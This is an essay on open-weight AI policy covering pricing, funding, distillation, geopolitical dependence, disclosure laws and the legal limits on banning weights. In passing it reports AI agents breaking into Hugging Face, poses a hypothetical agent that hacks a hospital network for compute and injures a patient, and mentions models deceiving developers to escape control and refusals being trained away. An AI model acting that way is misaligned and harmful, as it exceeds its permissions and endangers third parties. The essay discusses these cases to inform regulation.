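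These figures support the claim that open weights limit market power, especially for large volumes of routine work. They don't yet show that open models limit what closed developers can charge for the hardest tasks, where customers may be paying for the last few months of progress.

### Keeping data and models under one's own control

An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can keep all its data on them. Nagle says some companies wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

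Most of OpenRouter's customers don't get this protection, because they send their requests to a host. They can change hosts, but whichever host they use still sees their data. theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, scores open weights well on control but warns that organisations without the skill to run a model will use a managed service and lose some of that control.

Running a leading model well is expensive. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a recorded conversation with the policy writer, Lambert guesses that turning a model with two trillion weights into a system like Claude might take 80 groups of Nvidia chips and cost $100,000 a day. It would also take expertise in the software that lets the model use tools. A bank could afford that, but a clinic would have to use a smaller model or rent a larger one.

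### Computing power, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even very open AI does little by itself to reduce the concentration of power. A few companies own the data centres, hold the largest datasets and reach billions of people through their existing products. They also maintain many of the tools that other developers use. A start-up that builds on a free model may still rent computers from Microsoft and sell its product through Google's app store. Widder and colleagues add that large companies can benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements to open models, and can appeal to openness to argue against regulation.

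The signatories to the July letter fit this objection quite well. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta own much of the computing power and distribution that Widder and colleagues describe, and they evidently don't expect open weights to take it away. The signatories also ask for public help with computing and datasets, which start-ups wouldn't need if free weights were enough.

Despite this objection, open weights let a customer who dislikes one cloud company run the same model at another, and the low prices on OpenRouter suggest that providers do compete in this way. Without open weights, the companies that own the computers could also control access to the models. More companies can afford to run a finished model than to train one, so open weights reduce model developers' power but probably increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

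Brookings is also concerned that if a few closed developers dominate American AI, they may persuade the government to write rules that keep out new competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. That fear is reasonable, but an alliance of 235 companies, including several of the largest in the world, can also lobby for its interests.

### Who pays for open models

Customers pay very little for open models, so somebody else usually has to pay for the training. As a simplified example, suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $0.25 per million tokens to run.

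| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.30, because other hosts compete |
| Developer's margin | $1.75 | $0.05 |
| Tokens it must sell to recover $500 million | 286 trillion | 10,000 trillion |

The open developer has to sell 35 times as many tokens, even though its customers can buy the same model elsewhere. For comparison, OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the platform's total for all models at 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November.

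Developers have several ways to make up the difference. Brookings lists adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents that do a company's work. Others use open models to support another business, such as Nvidia's chip sales or Meta's advertising, which could use cheaper AI. Investors may also fund a developer for years in the hope of later profits. According to the State of AI Report, the American start-up Reflection raised $2 billion from investors including Nvidia. Lambert is sceptical of Reflection's plan to sell models that run on customers' own machines, because a closed developer could offer the same service with suitable protections.

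Chinese companies have had another reason to publish, since many foreign customers would hesitate to send their data to China. Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) examines the Chinese government's own reasons. Open weights help compensate for China's shortage of computing power, and they give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

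Most of these reasons could disappear. Li's "right now" suggests that a company might close its models once customers trust it. A chip company or an advertiser may decide that giving away a model costs more than it brings in. Lambert doubts that anyone will keep publishing frontier models to support another business when the investment reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors can lose patience, and governments can forbid a release. A user therefore can't assume that a developer's next model will be open just because its last one was.

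This matters to countries that build national models on another developer's weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six such projects based wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. It warns that if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed, many other projects will have to find a new base model.

One solution would be for many users to share the cost. Lambert suggests a consortium of companies that are too small to spend a billion dollars each on a model but could contribute millions. Ball adds that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could take part. According to Ball, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a global consortium is inevitable because AI is too important for one country to own.

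A consortium wouldn't need to profit from selling access, because its members want to use the model themselves. But they would have to agree on what to build, and any of them could download the result without paying. Lambert thinks the Swiss public project has done good work but has been held back by staff turnover and the difficulties of running a consortium. Ball, who later joined OpenAI, doubts that a global consortium would be good for the world. Both worry that if every model were free, nobody would have enough revenue to pay for the next one.

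The July letter requests public money for computing and datasets, a more modest step that could support many smaller teams without requiring a government to choose one model. Ai2, where Lambert worked at the time of the conversation, had budgets on the order of $100 million. Lambert said its models were a foundation for research but falling behind the frontier. Public funding on that scale would help science and smaller businesses more than it would limit the market power of the largest developers.

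### Distillation

A developer with less money can also catch up through distillation, which means training its own model on a competitor's answers. This is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of output for GPT-5 in November 2025. At that price, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. Paying experts $50 for each answer would cost $50 million.

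The developer still has to train a capable base model and pay for the computing, so distillation doesn't produce a frontier model for $50,000. It mostly saves the research needed to find out which examples and methods work. Amodei says distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their limited supply of chips would normally allow and brings them to within a few months of the American frontier, but doesn't think it can put them ahead.

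American officials have made increasingly serious accusations of distillation against Chinese companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology director, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform for secretly distilling American models. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

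It is less clear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. Uren reports that Ball, by then an OpenAI employee, didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view is fairly persuasive, since OpenAI would benefit from blaming copying. Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's effect and that changes in training methods are making it less important. The practice tasks that improved GLM-5.3's hacking support this view, since they didn't require a competitor's answers.

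Closed developers object that they pay for the research while a competitor uses the results to undercut them. If this happened often enough, they would have less reason to invest in better models. Customers gain from lower prices in the meantime. The complaint is awkward for companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without permission, although breaking a contract may be legally different from reading a public website.

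The July letter defends distillation as a common way to improve, evaluate and check models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Its signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but want targeted legal and commercial measures against them. Amodei agrees with that remedy. The remaining disagreement is mainly about which uses of distillation are legitimate. Using Claude to check a company's own small model is different from secretly copying Claude through thousands of accounts, but both use Claude's outputs to train or test another model.

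Developers can also try to prevent distillation themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. The restriction may protect Anthropic's research, but it could also hinder outsiders who study a model by changing its reasoning and watching what it does next. Closed developers will probably show the public less as they worry more about copying.

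### Dependence between countries

The cheapest open models now come mostly from China. Models from Chinese companies accounted for 83 per cent of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter over the past year, and seven of the ten largest developers of such models were Chinese.

Political risk has made these models more attractive abroad. Ball says foreign governments already fear that an American president might switch off public services that depend on closed American models. That fear became more credible in June 2026, when US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promised customers frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". The technology analyst Saif Khan predicted at a Washington event that much of the world would prefer Chinese open-weight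 models, at least on the margin (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026).

But China can restrict its models too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The list includes model weights, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, treats the proposal as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to control the AI it depends on. CNAS describes it as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for open weights. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't stopping the supply now but is making clear that it can.

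The draft covers models that companies deploy overseas but exempts access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If China adopted it in that form and applied it strictly, foreign customers could still pay to use the best Chinese models but might not be able to download them. They would depend on a Chinese company and on the Chinese government, much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on the American government in June.

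Open weights give a country more protection than an API, but how much depends on who runs the model.

| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model at a foreign host | Open-weight model on the country's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can raise the price? | The developer | The host, though customers can move | No model supplier, but chips and electricity may cost more |
| Who can cut off the current model? | The developer or its government | The host or its government, though customers can move | No foreign government |
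| Who can withhold the next model? | The developer or its government | The developer or its government | The developer or its government |

Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall behind. If the best open model trails the frontier by three months and no new ones appear, its users will be fifteen months behind after a year. A country could continue training its copy, but it would need its own researchers and computing power.

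An article in Lawfare compares open weights with the subsidised telecommunications equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to countries such as Ethiopia. The equipment was cheap, but Ethiopia needed years and a rival supplier, also Chinese, to regain a strong position. The article argues that free weights could similarly tie a country to the Chinese chips, cloud services and software around them. The warning is useful, but a model is usually easier to replace than a telephone network, and many models can run on chips from other countries. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that publishing weights shifts the cost of computing to the countries that use them. Paying for their own computing also gives those countries some independence, if they can buy the chips.

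The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar point about Europe, saying that it would only exchange one dependence for another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. The best protection is probably to use models from several countries and keep the ability to run and adapt them domestically. The American and French releases of late 2026 gave buyers more alternatives, though weaker ones.

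## Whether the law should require disclosure

A country that switches from one foreign model to another may still know very little about the risks of either. Most of what the public knows about a frontier model is what its developer chose to publish. Supporters of mandatory disclosure argue that AI companies expose people to risks those people can't see, that competition gives companies too little reason to reveal those risks, and that companies would be more careful if they had to reveal them.

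### The case for a legal duty

The breach of Hugging Face showed that the public can bear risks it doesn't know about, since only OpenAI could see the early signs. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post.

In theory, markets could reward disclosure without any law. Suppose three companies would score 90, 60 and 30 on a safety test, and customers assume that a company which publishes nothing is average, at 60. The company with 90 gains by publishing its score. Customers then know that the two silent companies average 45, so the company with 60 publishes too, and customers can infer that the last company would score 30. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It works only if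 customers can check the scores and care about what the test measures, and if publishing costs little.

Those conditions mostly don't hold for AI safety. Customers can rarely check a safety claim, and publishing a bad result may help somebody sue the company. Much of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. The low scores on Stanford's transparency index suggest that most companies have lost little by staying silent, although IBM's customers do seem to reward disclosure. The case for requiring disclosure is therefore stronger for dangers to third parties than for facts that business customers already ask about.

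Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether disclosure rules change companies' behaviour. American factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies' shares lost value when the first figures came out, which suggests that investors noticed. But factories estimate their own releases, and other pollution laws became stricter over the same period, so disclosure may not explain the whole fall.

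Restaurant hygiene grades are a less clear-cut example. Los Angeles County introduced them for restaurant windows in 1998, and Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 per cent. People cited this for years as proof that disclosure works. Daniel Ho and colleagues later found, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), that a record salmonella outbreak had hit southern California just before the grades came in. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same fall.

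Disclosure can make behaviour worse. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and sicker patients fared worse. An AI company that must publish its test results could similarly choose easier tests, or avoid testing for abilities it would rather not report.

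Mandatory disclosure probably changes behaviour most when the information is simple, comparable and hard to fake, and when readers can act on it. AI safety reports don't yet meet those conditions, so the claim that disclosure would make developers more careful is the weakest part of the case for requiring it. But the information can be useful to a government even if it doesn't directly change how companies behave. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. That is a good reason to require incident reports, even if customers don't read them.

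### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts such a model on the European market, has four main duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must keep an up-to-date account of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request.
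- **Information for downstream users.** Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting notices from rights holders who don't want their work used.
- **A summary of training content.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what it trained the model on, using an official template.

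Only the summary has to be public, but it covers training data, one of the subjects companies voluntarily disclose least about.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify, because Meta's licence restricts commercial use. The exemption doesn't cover copyright or the training summary. Recital 104, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the sensible reason that publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data. The same reasoning could apply to the technical documentation, since weights don't reveal the developer's test results either. The exemption spares small open developers some paperwork, but it accepts published weights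 in place of information that the weights don't contain.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the recital, a model's openness is then not enough to excuse its provider. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce the risks it finds, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. *GPAI models* quotes both these duties and the threshold.

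A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26 operations, about eight times as much computing as this model used, so none of them would cover it. Outsiders often can't do this calculation, because developers keep their training compute secret.

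The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. But the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It didn't postpone enforcement of the rules on models. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to read the delays as a general slowdown.

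Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model and order changes. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

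The summer's break-ins are already testing how far these powers reach. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research before release, and one of the OpenAI models involved had never been released. If the Act doesn't cover such models, it misses some of the incidents that outsiders are least able to discover.

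### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws that share most of their wording. They are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the amended RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to "frontier developers" that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

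Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. A start-up could probably write this report in an afternoon. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. It must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks, limits them and protects its weights from theft. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

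Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit terms, deadlines and fines below for Illinois come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start dates. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists what New York dropped from its law.

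| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| If someone is in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
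| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Source | California Legislature | New York State Senate; MultiState | Illinois General Assembly; DWT |

DWT, a law firm, thinks these laws amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, call state AI laws a patchwork. DWT's description fits these three laws better, because their definitions match and a company that reports within 72 hours everywhere will also meet California's deadline.

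The laws let companies decide much of what they disclose. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it if it does not. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little.

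The three states' fines are small. A first violation in any of them could cost a company at most $1 million, while the EU could fine a company with revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million. The state laws also cover a narrow range of information. None of them requires a developer to disclose its training data or compute, though California has a separate law on training data.

### National rules in China and the United States

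China has had national rules on generative AI services since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence opinion, it must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. If inspectors ask, it must also explain where its training data came from, how much there is, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. This information goes mainly to the state, so regulators may know a good deal about a model whose developer publishes almost nothing. The rules are largely about controlling what the service produces, and they don't cover a company that uses a model without offering it to the public.

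The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of the pending bills on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would exceed California's maximum by the fifth day.

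The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026)). An executive order of December 2025 had already told federal agencies to challenge state laws they considered too burdensome. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), one likely argument against these laws is that disclosure rules violate companies' constitutional right to free speech by forcing them to speak. The state laws let a company satisfy their incident rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

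### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

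The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies may therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. An agreement is also easier to revise than a statute if the first audits go badly.

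Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the accord's deadlines. The accord also binds only its signatories, so it doesn't cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Amazon or Mistral. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, and the first audits should help it decide what such a law should require.

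### The same accident with a closed and an open model

Suppose someone tells an AI agent to speed up a slow computer system. To find spare computing power, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down a monitoring system, and a patient is injured as a result. The state laws treat loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury, so one injured patient is enough to meet the definition.

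In one version of the accident, a large closed developer's own staff are running the agent, and the developer also sells the model in Europe. At noon on 1 March 2028, its security team works out what happened. The developer must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March, to California by 16 March, and to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

In the other version, a small computer contractor has downloaded an open-weight model, trained away its refusals and run it on its own machines. The contractor knows what happened but has no duty to report it under these laws, because it used far too little computing to count as a frontier developer. The EU's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing used for the original.

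The company that published the weights may have a duty to report the accident, since the state laws cover any incident "pertaining to" its frontier models. New York's governor evidently expected this to include modified copies. Her December 2025 memo, which DWT quotes, says that a developer reporting on a model changed by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge. The reporting section of the amended act doesn't repeat this, so it is somewhat unclear how much the publisher must find out. The company's deadline starts only when it learns of the accident, and it has no logs from the contractor's machines.

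| Law | Closed developer | Publisher of the open weights | Contractor with the modified copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Must report by 16 March | Probably must report, within 15 days of finding out | No duty |
| New York and Illinois | Must report by 4 March | Probably must report, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | No duty |
| EU | Must report without undue delay | Must report if the model poses systemic risk and the publisher finds out | No duty, unless its own training was very extensive |
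| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

If the publisher trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations, nobody has to report the accident to any of the three states. If the training also fell below the EU's threshold, nobody has to report the accident to the AI Office either. The hospital may have to report the break-in under other laws, but it might never learn that an AI model was responsible. The states let members of the public report incidents, but this helps only if someone realises what happened. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by requiring businesses to report serious accidents with any powerful model they run, though criminals wouldn't comply.

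The laws can miss incidents at closed developers as well. California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but no one is known to have been killed or injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. That left a clause on models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, which applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Whether the clause covered this incident is arguable. A law meant to give early warning should clearly cover a near miss this serious.

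### Designing around the objections

Companies object that mandatory disclosure would expose trade secrets. The state laws let them redact secrets from published documents, provided they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports and internal risk assessments go to the state confidentially, and the public gets an anonymised yearly summary. American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could collect the near misses that the current laws leave out.

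The drawback of confidentiality is that the public has to trust an office it can't check. Confidentiality is easier to justify for a company's secrets than for the government's own rules. In September 2026 a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework under which federal officials review frontier models before release (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Publishing the framework wouldn't reveal how any company built its model.

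Attackers could also learn from a detailed report, especially if it describes a weakness that other developers share. A company can tell the regulator at once and publish the details after a repair, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. This works less well for open weights, because a repair doesn't reach existing copies. Some details may therefore have to stay confidential for much longer. A state office that collects these reports will also attract thieves. California and New York both require precautions to limit who can read the reports on internal use.

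The cost to small developers is a weaker objection to these particular laws. A start-up that never trains a frontier model has no duties under them, and only large developers face the fines or have to write a framework. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and makes large developers pay for its new office.

Exempting small developers carries a risk because their models can be dangerous too, as California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53. New York's original bill would have covered some developers that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, but the amended act dropped this provision. California's technology department must now recommend changes to the thresholds every year, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can tell who is covered. A better rule might also test what a model can do, so that it would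 cover a cheap model with a rare and dangerous ability.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody verifies the reports. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this deters a company only if someone might find out. Whistleblowers and the EU's power to examine a model directly both help. Among the states, Illinois goes furthest. Its engrossed bill bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and gives the auditor unredacted documents. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the documents on company premises and take no copies.

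Even so, the audits may show less than people expect. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they check whether companies follow their own standards, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, says that no mature industry of frontier AI auditors exists yet. Under the engrossed bill, even the state would receive the auditor's report with the company's redactions, so officials would find it hard to judge whether the redactions are fair. Regulators should be able to read the full report, and the law should set minimum requirements for what companies must test and commit to in their frameworks. New York could start on those requirements without new legislation, because the RAISE Act lets its new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements.

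## Whether governments can restrict open weights

A regulator may learn from a developer's safety report that a model is dangerous, but the American disclosure laws don't let it stop the developer from publishing the weights. Uren reported that by July 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both signalled that they might go further. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on the kind of ban, because people use the word for at least four measures.

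| Measure | Where it acts | Who can get round it | Main legal obstacle in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a developer from publishing | At the developer, before copies exist | Developers in other countries, thieves and leakers | Constitutional protection of free speech |
| Control exports | When weights, or access to a model, go to a foreigner | Anyone who can download a published copy | Export rules exclude most published material |
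| Stop hosting and downloads | At download sites and cloud companies | Anyone who uses a foreign site or already has a copy | Free speech, and limits on the president's emergency powers |
| Stop use by government or critical industries | At the buyer | Suppliers who don't know, or don't say, which model their product contains | Few for government purchases; private industries need a law or regulation |

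### Stopping a developer from publishing

Only a ban on publishing can keep a model's weights from everyone outside the company, because it applies before anyone else has a copy. It is also fairly easy to enforce, since few companies can train a model near the frontier and governments know who they are. But a government can restrict only the developers it has power over, so an American ban would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

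In the United States, an order not to publish may count as a prior restraint, meaning the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts seldom allow this. The best-known software precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. According to an article in Lawfare, a district court held that both Bernstein's academic paper and the program's source code were speech, and that the restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, which leaves the case a weaker precedent than people often assume.

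The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may not cover model weights. Nobody can read weights the way people can read source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so this conclusion suits its aims. Even so, they think a rule against open release would be a prior restraint.

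Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have "a clear claim" to protection as pure speech, because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, the government would have to show that any restriction was narrow and had a compelling reason behind it. Preventing a biological attack would surely be a compelling reason, but a rule that stopped every model above a certain size would be much harder to justify.

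Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A regulator that had 30 days to object to a release and then had to persuade a judge would stand a better chance in court than one that could leave an application unanswered for a year.

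### Why published weights escape export controls

Export controls let a government decide who may receive a sensitive item. In the United States, the Commerce Department issues most licences, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export. The rules exclude most published material. Licensing depends on the exporter knowing who will receive the item, but a developer that posts model weights publicly can't check each recipient.

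This exclusion can have odd results. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted weights that the public could download. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Removing the exemption wouldn't solve the problem. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls on open models would probably be easy to get around, and could disrupt innovation and reduce American influence. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks, much as the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework does.

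Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right "chokepoints". One candidate is the period before release, when the weights are an ordinary secret file and a government can require a licence to send them abroad. A government can also restrict the chips that foreign developers need to train their next model, or regulate the cloud companies that run large models for other people.

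The Commerce Department's Entity List is of limited use for restricting open weights. It requires American companies to get a licence before sending controlled goods and technology to listed organisations, but it doesn't control what Americans get from them. In July 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and additions to the list would be "on the table" for Chinese AI companies accused of distillation. But Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model.

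Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do business with a developer. They might stop an American cloud company from signing the agreement that Moonshot requires of large hosts, but it is less clear that they could stop free downloads. The law that gives the president most of these emergency powers exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when blocking the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A court would have to decide whether the exemption covers model weights.

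### The June 2026 withdrawal

The Commerce Department used export law in a new way on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restrictions lasted until 1 July.

Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes these controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Anthropic's customers had received only the models' answers, never the weights. If such access counts as an export, the government can restrict a closed model at any time after its release.

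Masnick (2026), who founded the technology blog Techdirt, reports that Amazon alerted the government to the way around the models' safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors but also sells its own models. The episode shows how much a company could gain or lose when one report leads to the withdrawal of a competitor's models.

A US executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in the same month, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls this a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair, because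 companies that have seen this happen will hesitate to release a frontier model before officials agree.

Such a system would be harder on developers who release open weights. If officials approve a closed model and later discover a dangerous flaw, they can still restrict access to it, as they did with Anthropic's models in June. They can't do this once people have downloaded the weights, so officials have good reason to demand more evidence and take longer before approving an open release. A small developer without income from an API may also find it harder to wait. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could use a directive like the one in June to stop an American company from publishing weights. The weights would still be secret when the directive arrived, but the company could argue that publishing them would take them outside the export rules.

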